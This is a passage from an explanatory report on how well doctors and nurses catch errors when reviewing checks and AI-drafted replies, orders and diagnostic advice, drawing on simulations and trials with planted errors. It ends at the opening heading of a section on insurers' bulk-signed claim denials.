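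Results were better where the policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a check. They asked for one on 416 of 1,577 such doses, and errors were less common with a check (29 per 100) than without (37 per 100). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure gets more attention from her colleague than one who is following a rule, but the study was not randomised, so it can't establish that.

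Simulations with planted errors give a more direct estimate of the catch rate. In one randomised trial, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-checking found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-checking. Sometimes the second nurse talked the first out of a justified worry. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step containing the error without recognising it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double check.

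Safety specialists disagree about how hospitals should respond to the limited evidence on double checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, of very uneven quality, and concluded that there was insufficient evidence of a benefit. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but still defends independent checks when hospitals use them judiciously.

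A doctor reviewing an AI agent's draft is doing a primed check, because she sees the drug, dose and quantity before forming her own view. Automation bias may make the draft harder to question when it comes from a language model.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, a simulated baggage search, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely find anything answer "nothing there" sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. They also look at fewer of the objects in front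 of them.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work.

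The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to raise detection, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was showing searchers short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but this also produced more false alarms.

Reviewing an accurate agent's drafts resembles visual search in that errors are rare and the reviewer decides when to stop looking. But a radiologist searching for a tumour has the whole image in front of her and knows roughly what a tumour looks like. A wrong prescription renewal can look exactly like a correct one, because the evidence against it is in a kidney test on another screen. The doctor has to think of opening that test and then compare it with the draft, which the visual-search experiments did not measure. Reviewers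 are probably at least as tempted to stop early when continuing means searching the chart, so the effect is very likely in the same direction, though its size could be quite different.

The laboratory figures are also less alarming than those for the clinic imagined earlier, because the catch rate falls from 93% to 70% rather than from 70% to 10%. If 500 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and reviewers caught 93% of them, 35 errors would pass. If only 10 were wrong and reviewers caught 70%, 3 would pass.

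Drug alerts produce constant false alarms and only rarely flag a real problem. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers in Korea reviewed 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, but they had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override. A hospital that adds warnings to an agent's drafts to keep reviewers attentive could easily recreate this problem.

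### What made checks work

Two people who work separately are less likely to make the same mistake, but hospitals have rarely made double checks truly independent. An approval screen could enforce independence by requiring the doctor to enter a dose before it shows the agent's. The doctor would then do much of the work the draft was supposed to save, so clinics would probably accept this only for dangerous drugs.

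*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip or shorten checks. Because this evidence is about whether nurses follow the procedure, it doesn't show how many errors they would catch in a quieter ward.

The pharmacist review in Leuven is the best example of a check with something specific to verify. For the blood-thinner alerts, the pharmacists could check whether the patient was due to receive both drugs at once. They found 88 such cases among 8,159 overrides, and the doctors accepted all their recommendations. Such cases were about as rare as the targets in Wolfe's experiment, but the pharmacists knew what they were looking for and where in the record to find it. Nobody planted errors, so the number the pharmacists missed is unknown.

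A specific item on the screen may not be enough by itself, as with the Mayo Clinic's red crosses. Reviewing prescriptions was a separate job for Leuven's pharmacists, whereas Mayo's doctors were trying to clear a queue.

In Sydney, double checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, even though most were primed. A doctor who spent that long on each of 140 renewals would need almost fifteen hours, so a clinic that wants careful checks has to choose which drafts get them.

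## Doctors checking AI-written replies to patients

Clinics have used language models to draft replies to patients' messages since 2023, and researchers have tested how well doctors review such drafts by planting errors in them. The workload is also growing, with patients writing 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Office visits rose too, so the messages were not simply replacing appointments.

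### How a draft reaches the patient

A patient writes to the clinic through the patient portal of its record system. The software passes the message to a language model, often with some information from the patient's chart, and the model drafts a reply. At NYU Langone Health in New York, clinicians could start with the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

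The AI's draft reaches the patient only if a clinician sends it, so this is level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. But a reply has fewer safeguards after approval than a prescription, which a pharmacist sees before the patient takes the drug. If a clinician approves a reply that tells a patient with a blood clot to rest her leg, nobody else checks it before she reads it.

In a 2024 study that TechTarget described, Danielle Bitterman's team had GPT-4 answer 100 hypothetical patient questions. Radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of the drafts they assessed could cause severe harm if sent unedited, mostly because GPT-4 misjudged how urgent the problem was. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, but the study showed that reviewers have to check whether a draft gets the urgency right.

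### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that directly measured how often physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

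Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four flawed AI drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

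For each of the four faulty drafts, between 5 and 7 of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) corrected the error adequately. Only five dealt with the child's diabetic emergency. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the errors. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

| What physicians did with each faulty draft | Number out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
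| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 | 25%–35% |
| Edited the draft but left the error in | 4 to 8 | 20%–40% |
| Sent the draft unedited | 7 to 9 | 35%–45% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two by subtraction. It matters because hospitals can easily count edits, and a hospital that treated an edit as proof of review would have concluded that the physicians in this row had reviewed the draft. They had read it closely enough to change something but still sent the error.

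After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy, and 15 that they were safe to use. Nineteen had sent at least one error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. A hospital that surveyed these doctors about the tool would have received encouraging answers, even though they missed most of the serious mistakes.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention automation bias, workload, and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the draft offers a plausible one. These misses differ from the ibuprofen case, where the chart did not contain the evidence. The child's symptoms were in the message the physician was answering, so a physician who read that message before the draft and formed her own view had a fair chance of recognising the emergency.

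*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied an early deployment at UC San Diego, where replies based on a draft included a statement telling patients that the text had been "reviewed and edited by" their physician. For each faulty reply in the simulation, that statement would have been untrue for seven to nine of the 20 physicians.

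The catch rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 physicians. A standard 95% confidence interval for the diabetes draft runs from about 11% to 47%. The physicians may have been less careful because nobody's health depended on the replies, though knowing that researchers would read their answers may have made them more careful. Every message also came with a draft, so the simulation didn't measure how many physicians would have missed the child's condition when writing from scratch, though some probably would have.

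The simulation also had a high share of errors, 4 in 18 drafts (22%). In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report that an automatic checker flagged at least one error in 307 of 1,570 drafts (20%) from Stanford's live system, but many of those errors were matters of tone or length. An overlooked diabetic emergency must be far less common than one draft in 18. If dangerous errors are rarer in a real inbox, the low-prevalence effect suggests that doctors would catch a smaller share of them.

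### How much of a draft a doctor would change

A doctor who spots every error may still have a lot to rewrite. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) tried to estimate how much, using primary care messages from a large rural health system. They presented their paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July.

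The researchers began with 610,000 portal messages from January 2020 to September 2024. They paired patients' messages with clinicians' written replies, which gave 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients. They set aside about 144,000 of these for training models and used the remaining 2,000 to build test sets totaling 700 messages.

Seegmiller and colleagues compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately. They write that their hospital network did not allow them to use the models on live messages. No doctor edited a draft in the study, and nobody timed the work. However, Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), describes the portal as using AI to draft doctors' replies.

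The team tested three small models that a hospital can run itself (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) and three larger ones (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS). To protect patients' privacy, the team gave the larger models only 100 partly synthetic messages. Another model compared each draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to delete and add.

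Suppose a model drafts ten sentences and the doctor wants to send five, two of which the draft already covers. Then 20% of the draft is usable, and it covers 40% of her reply. Seegmiller and colleagues score drafts by the harmonic mean of these two shares, which here is about 27%. The best result in the study, a score of 26%, came from Gemini with a prompt that explained what good replies contain. About 20% of the content in its drafts was usable, and the drafts covered 43% of the clinician's reply.

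The researchers read that score as a 26% reduction in editing, but their baseline is unusual because it includes deleting the draft as well as writing a new reply. In the example, the doctor deletes eight sentences and adds three, making 11 changes. Replacing the whole draft would take 15, so she saves 27%. Starting from a blank page, she would have written only five sentences. Deleting is quicker than writing, but she has to read the eight unwanted sentences before she can safely remove them.

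A draft can need editing even when it contains no errors, because doctors answer the same message in different ways and no single draft will suit all of them. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 24%. By this measure, the best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's.

Some of the differences matter for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Such questions appeared in 2% and 5%, respectively, of the small models' drafts when the models had no special prompting or training. Those drafts offered a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, while the physician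 asked whether she could be pregnant.

This sort of mistake is hard to spot because every sentence in the draft may be reasonable, and the reviewer has to notice that a question is missing. The blood clot and the child's diabetes in Biro's simulation were also omissions. Training the small models on improved replies considerably raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms, to 29%, and about medication, to 20%.

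All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The drafting tool also matters. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale for quality, drafts from the record-system vendor Epic averaged 2.95, while a hospital's own set-ups of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the hospital's drafts to need less editing, but they did not edit any drafts, and the study did not establish whether the drafts were safe.

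### When review takes longer than writing

A doctor writing a reply from scratch reads the patient's message, checks the chart if necessary, and types. To review an AI draft properly, she does the same reading and checking, then reads the draft, compares it with what she found, and corrects it. The draft saves her only the typing, which may take less time than the extra reading when the answer is short and she already knows it.

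Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, reports in the university's announcement that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But he thinks editing 75% of a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply herself. He guesses that drafts become substantially useful when doctors edit less than 30% of them. If his percentages are comparable with the study's scores, even the best drafts were near the point where they stop saving time.

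Records of live use show small time savings at best. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues, covers 75 healthcare professionals at NYU Langone between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff started with the draft 19.4% of the time. According to NYU Tandon, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. The comparison was not randomised, and staff may have picked drafts for the easier messages.

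Even if the drafts did cause the whole saving, the time spent reading rejected drafts could have cancelled it out. For every 100 drafts shown, staff used about 19, saving roughly 466 seconds in total, and rejected the other 81. If they spent more than about six seconds reading each rejected draft, they saved no time overall. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* likewise reports that reviewing and editing drafts might offset long-term gains in efficiency. The system also drafted a reply to every incoming message, although 80% of messages received no reply.

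Other deployments had similar results. Tai-Seale and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In a Stanford pilot with 162 clinicians, reported by Physician's Weekly, reading, writing and reply times did not change, though the clinicians who answered surveys said the tool benefited their well-being. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a study in which adopting a drafting tool was associated with longer turnaround overall, although the drafts themselves were linked to faster replies. Clinicians in that study did no less work after hours.

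*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the longest to edit individually, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A doctor could therefore spend much of her editing effort on appointment details and have less left for the paragraph that explains a test result.

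Doctors have a reason to skim the drafts. Clinics buy the tool to save time, and a doctor who checks every draft against the chart may save none. If she skims a draft and sends it because it seems plausible, she avoids the checking and most of the typing, and the log looks the same as if she had checked it. In Biro's simulation, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Some of that reduction may have come from thinking less about the patients' symptoms.

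This incentive remains as drafts improve, and it could grow stronger. The doctor spends less time fixing errors, but carefully checking a correct draft takes about as long as before. Checking then becomes most of her remaining work, and she rarely finds an error.

### Clinicians who discard most drafts

Defenders of the approval step can argue that clinicians don't seem to be rubber-stamping drafts, since they reject most of them. NYU's staff passed over about four in five. In the Stanford sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, clinicians used 132 of 1,570 drafts (8%).

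Clinicians also seem to have chosen the better drafts. The automatic checker found 36 errors in the 132 drafts they used, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 errors in the 1,438 they discarded, or 0.69 per draft. Picking 132 drafts at random would have left about 86 errors, so their choices avoided about 50 errors, or 58%, before any editing began. Biro's catch rate does not include this safety benefit, because it starts with doctors who are already reviewing and editing a draft.

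But clinicians were best at avoiding obvious errors. The drafts they used were less likely to address the patient by the wrong name, contain another patient's data or leave the question half answered. A few subtler problems were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failures to escalate care (up 1.1 percentage points) and missing advice about when to seek help. With so few used drafts, differences of that size amount to one or two cases at most. Still, they fit what Chen and colleagues had expected, that clinicians would be put off by obvious flaws but miss errors in clinical reasoning.

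The checker may have missed some errors in the drafts. A physician who reviewed 100 of them found problems with clinical reasoning in 54, while the checker found such problems in 36. The checker was more likely to flag problems with the writing. Its count for the used drafts could therefore be too low for clinical reasoning errors, which matter most. But it examined the drafts before clinicians edited them, so some of the 36 errors never reached a patient.

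Clinicians also discard drafts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. At NYU, physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% over the study as the hospital improved its prompts. If a vendor makes drafts shorter and friendlier without making them more medically accurate, clinicians will probably use more of them, and discarding will then protect patients less. In the formula for released errors, discarding lowers the number of drafts, N, but doesn't improve the catch rate for those that remain.

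The NYU and Stanford figures count all the drafts that staff used, edited or not, so they don't show how often clinicians send a draft unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that drafts in live pilots almost always needed editing before a clinician sent them. That suggests unedited replies are less common in practice than in the simulation.

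AI-written notes of patient visits offer a rough comparison. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that spread must reflect specialty and taste, but it is so wide that a hospital's average would be a poor guide to how any one doctor reviews.

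A complete log of edits would not show what share of errors doctors catch, because doctors can edit a draft without correcting its errors, as some physicians did with Biro's faulty drafts. A clinic could measure that share by planting errors in a few live drafts, provided the software blocks any reply that still contains one. The clinic would also have to tell its doctors that it runs these tests, which might make them read more carefully for a while.

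## Trials that gave doctors wrong AI advice

Every physician in the patient-message simulation reviewed the same four faulty drafts, so there was no comparison group that saw correct drafts. Trials of AI advice on diagnosis have included such a group. These trials test advice rather than drafts, but they measure more directly how much a wrong AI answer worsens a doctor's judgment.

### Planted errors in three cases out of six

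Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

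The main score measures physicians' clinical reasoning as well as whether they named the right disease. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed each one, their top choice and sensible next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Raw gap | Reported gap (95% confidence interval) |
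|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The reported gap is adjusted using a statistical model that estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. Such models usually account for differences between doctors and between cases. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group could easily have stronger doctors or easier cases by chance. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the group with flawed advice probably had a slight advantage of this kind, which hid part of the damage.

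Both gaps understate the effect of wrong advice on a single case, because half of the flawed group's cases came with correct advice. If the physicians scored 84.9% on those, like the other group, they must have averaged about 61.7% on the three cases with errors to bring their overall average down to 73.3%. That is a drop of 23 points. The same calculation for the top-choice diagnosis gives a drop of 29 points. Some physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But physicians who spotted one error may have started to distrust the correct advice too. If that lowered the group's average on the cases with correct advice below 84.9%, the drop on the flawed cases was smaller than 23 points.

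Everyone in the trial had taken the training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. But after 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, these physicians were still susceptible to errors that the researchers had planted in half the cases.

Experience in the specialty seems to give partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

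Doctors could also be asked to judge, case by case, whether to trust the AI. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Those who did the exercise diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a study. The physicians who did the exercise judged correctly whether to trust the AI in 61.5% of cases. They diagnosed 54.5% of those cases correctly, but only 20.8% of the rest. Knowing when to trust the AI would help a great deal, but to know this reliably, a doctor would already have to be able to spot its errors.

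### Whether it matters that the advice came from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A misleading referral letter or a colleague's confident wrong guess can also lead a doctor toward the wrong diagnosis. Both groups in Qazi's trial had advice from ChatGPT, and they differed only in whether it contained planted errors. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that the harm was greater because a machine gave the advice, so it may not have isolated automation bias.

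A third group could settle this if its members read the same wrong text but were told it came from an experienced colleague. If they did as badly as the physicians who thought it came from ChatGPT, the wrong information itself would explain the errors. If they did better, the difference would measure automation bias. A fourth group, given no advice, would show how many of the cases physicians get wrong unaided.

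*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how correct and wrong advice affected physicians reading chest X-rays. Each of the 265 physicians reviewed eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but human experts had written all of it. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

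The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no less likely to follow it when it was wrong. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and about 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Nothing the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be in which group.

These results support Zwaan and her co-authors, but they don't settle whether the same is true of language models, because the advice in 2021 was not a fluent, reasoned answer of the kind ChatGPT writes. The label can also matter. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study that used the same materials but gave only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI.

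Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared consultations with and without AI advice in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a simulation study from Spain. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140. The company that makes the assistant employs one of the researchers. The wrong suggestions were the assistant's own errors, not ones planted for the study.

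The doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points (confidence interval −3 to 37), so it could be due to chance. More notably, doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its answer, presumably because misleading symptoms led both to the same wrong diagnosis.

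This suggests that planted errors may make an approval step look more effective than it is. Researchers tend to plant errors that a competent doctor ought to recognise, but the reviewing doctor would have made some of a model's own errors herself. As with the ibuprofen missing from the chart, her review adds little protection against those errors, even if she never defers to the software.

The reason doctors sign wrong orders drafted by AI affects the choice of remedy. Teaching them about the weaknesses of chatbots makes sense if they trust machines too much. If any prepared answer misleads them, whatever its source, they need either to see evidence from outside the draft or to form their own view before reading it.

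### Traffic lights and citations

Qazi's group designed a follow-up trial to test whether warnings next to the advice would help. The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again describes six cases with planted errors in three, this time with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians see the same advice, but half also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, followed by a coloured light for each recommendation.

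Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If the last model had rated it at 85%, the average would be 90% and the light orange. The registration contains no results, so readers can only infer from the design where the lights might fail.

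A correct recommendation turns orange as soon as one model is 99% confident. If most recommendations are orange, including most of the correct ones, physicians could learn to ignore orange, much as they do with drug alerts, leaving red as the only useful signal.

The more dangerous failure is a wrong recommendation with a reassuring light. Averaging ratings from several models helps when their mistakes differ, because one low rating can lower the average, but not when they all make the same mistake. Here, one of the three raters is from the same model family that wrote the advice. The planted errors may also be unusually easy for the raters to detect. Researchers insert them into a model's advice, whereas the model's own errors are ones it treated as plausible. The lights could therefore perform better in a trial than in a clinic.

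Models are not always good at recognising hard cases either. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in their own diagnoses of skin conditions. Their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and barely differed between cases that dermatologists found easy and cases they found difficult. A clinic that sent only low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor would have missed many of the cases that most needed a doctor's review.

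The closest evidence on how doctors respond to misplaced reassurance comes from a study of AI answers shown with citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

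In 48 instances, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 instances when they considered none of the AI's citations supportive, but in only 8 of 23 when they considered at least one supportive. The cited passages were often about the right disease or drug, which made the wrong answer look well founded even though they could not really have established it.

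These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The persuasive citations may have accompanied harder questions, on which the physicians were less sure of themselves. If the citations were responsible, though, an incorrect green light could have a similar effect. Showing sources is still useful, but only if the reviewer reads the cited passage closely enough to see whether it proves the claim.

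### Whether doctors should judge before they see the AI's answer

The physicians in Chanda's study all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, but in 17 of the 48 instances they still gave up a correct one. Forming a view first is therefore not enough to protect a doctor from wrong advice. It may still be better than seeing the advice first, but testing that would require comparing the two orders.

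*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised to analyse a written case and then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. The researchers assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could revise them after reading its response. The researchers also used this second group's initial answers to measure how doctors scored without AI.

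| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These items make up 4 of the 19 available points and are closest to what a doctor has to check in an approval step. Doctors who saw the analysis first were also slightly faster, at 631 seconds a case against 688, but like the 3-point difference, this was not statistically significant.

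This result is weaker evidence against judging first than it seems, because the trial's scoring favored doctors who deferred to the AI. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone had the highest average score, about 87%, so a doctor who copied its answers would have done better than either group. When the AI is usually right, the order that makes doctors follow it more closely will tend to produce higher scores, even if it also makes them worse at catching its mistakes. Researchers would have to plant the same errors under both orders to find out which one helps doctors catch more of them.

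Some doctors in the trial made mistakes by following the AI. Among those who made their own judgment before reading the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read it and fell in 12, so about one change in five was for the worse. In Chanda's study, 23 of the 133 changes between a right and a wrong answer (17%) were for the worse. The two studies measured different things, but in both, doctors gained far more than they lost from an AI that was mostly right. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss the losses.

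When doctors judged a case first, the AI's answers drifted towards theirs, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. Such agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because it partly repeats the doctor's own opinion.

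In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in 21 variants of eight models, using 61 published cases. They gave each model the notes of an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The share of answers that included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. The models also repeated some of the clinician's harmful suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

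Newer models thus seem less prone to drift, and designers can avoid it entirely by running the AI before giving it the doctor's view. Agents that draft orders normally work this way already. The renewal is drafted before the doctor opens it, so her view can't influence the draft. If the screen also required her to check the order independently, the draft wouldn't influence her view either. Drift would return only if she discussed the order with the agent and asked it to revise the draft.

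### From paper cases to a queue of orders

The physicians in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and those in Everett's took more than ten. A doctor who spends thirty seconds on each renewal, about a twenty-fifth of that time, is less likely to look for findings that contradict the draft. The trials' scoring schemes explicitly rewarded looking for such findings.

Errors were also far more common in the trials than they should be in a working clinic. In Qazi's flawed group, half of the recommendations were wrong, so a physician who noticed one error had good reason to look for more. Where errors are rare, physicians would probably catch a smaller share of them, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see (the low-prevalence effect).

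The physicians' task in these trials also differed from approving a drafted order. The trials tested advice, which is level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale. The physicians had to write an answer in any case, so ignoring the AI took little extra work. A prepared order is level A2, and accepting it takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a new order and perhaps calling the patient. None of these trials measured how much this difference in effort favors accepting the draft.

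Other differences could make approval easier than the trials suggest. Renewing a familiar tablet is simpler than diagnosing an unfamiliar illness, the doctor may have known the patient for years, and a mistake would harm a real person. But in the easiest quarter of cases in the Spanish simulation, doctors were 7.7 points less accurate with the assistant than without it. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well unassisted doctors had done on them, which favours the unassisted group in the easy ones.

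A written case also gives the doctor all the relevant findings. The trials therefore measured how well doctors weigh evidence they already have, but not how often they would open another screen to look for more.

A trial of approval itself would have to give doctors a realistic queue of prepared orders in a test system, with few errors and little time for review. This would be expensive because each doctor would see few errors, so the trial would need many doctors. In a queue of 140 orders with a 1% error rate, a doctor would see one or two errors. To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 96 errors, and so roughly 70 doctors who each work through a full queue. To compare two designs of the approval screen, they would need at least twice as many doctors.

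## Insurance denials signed in bulk

In many American states, one of a health insurer's own doctors must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Software can prepare the refusal, but a doctor has to issue it. Insurers have worked this way for years, on a much larger scale than any clinic. Two disputes, over Cigna's PxDx system and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, are about how much the human review accomplished.

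### What happened at Cigna

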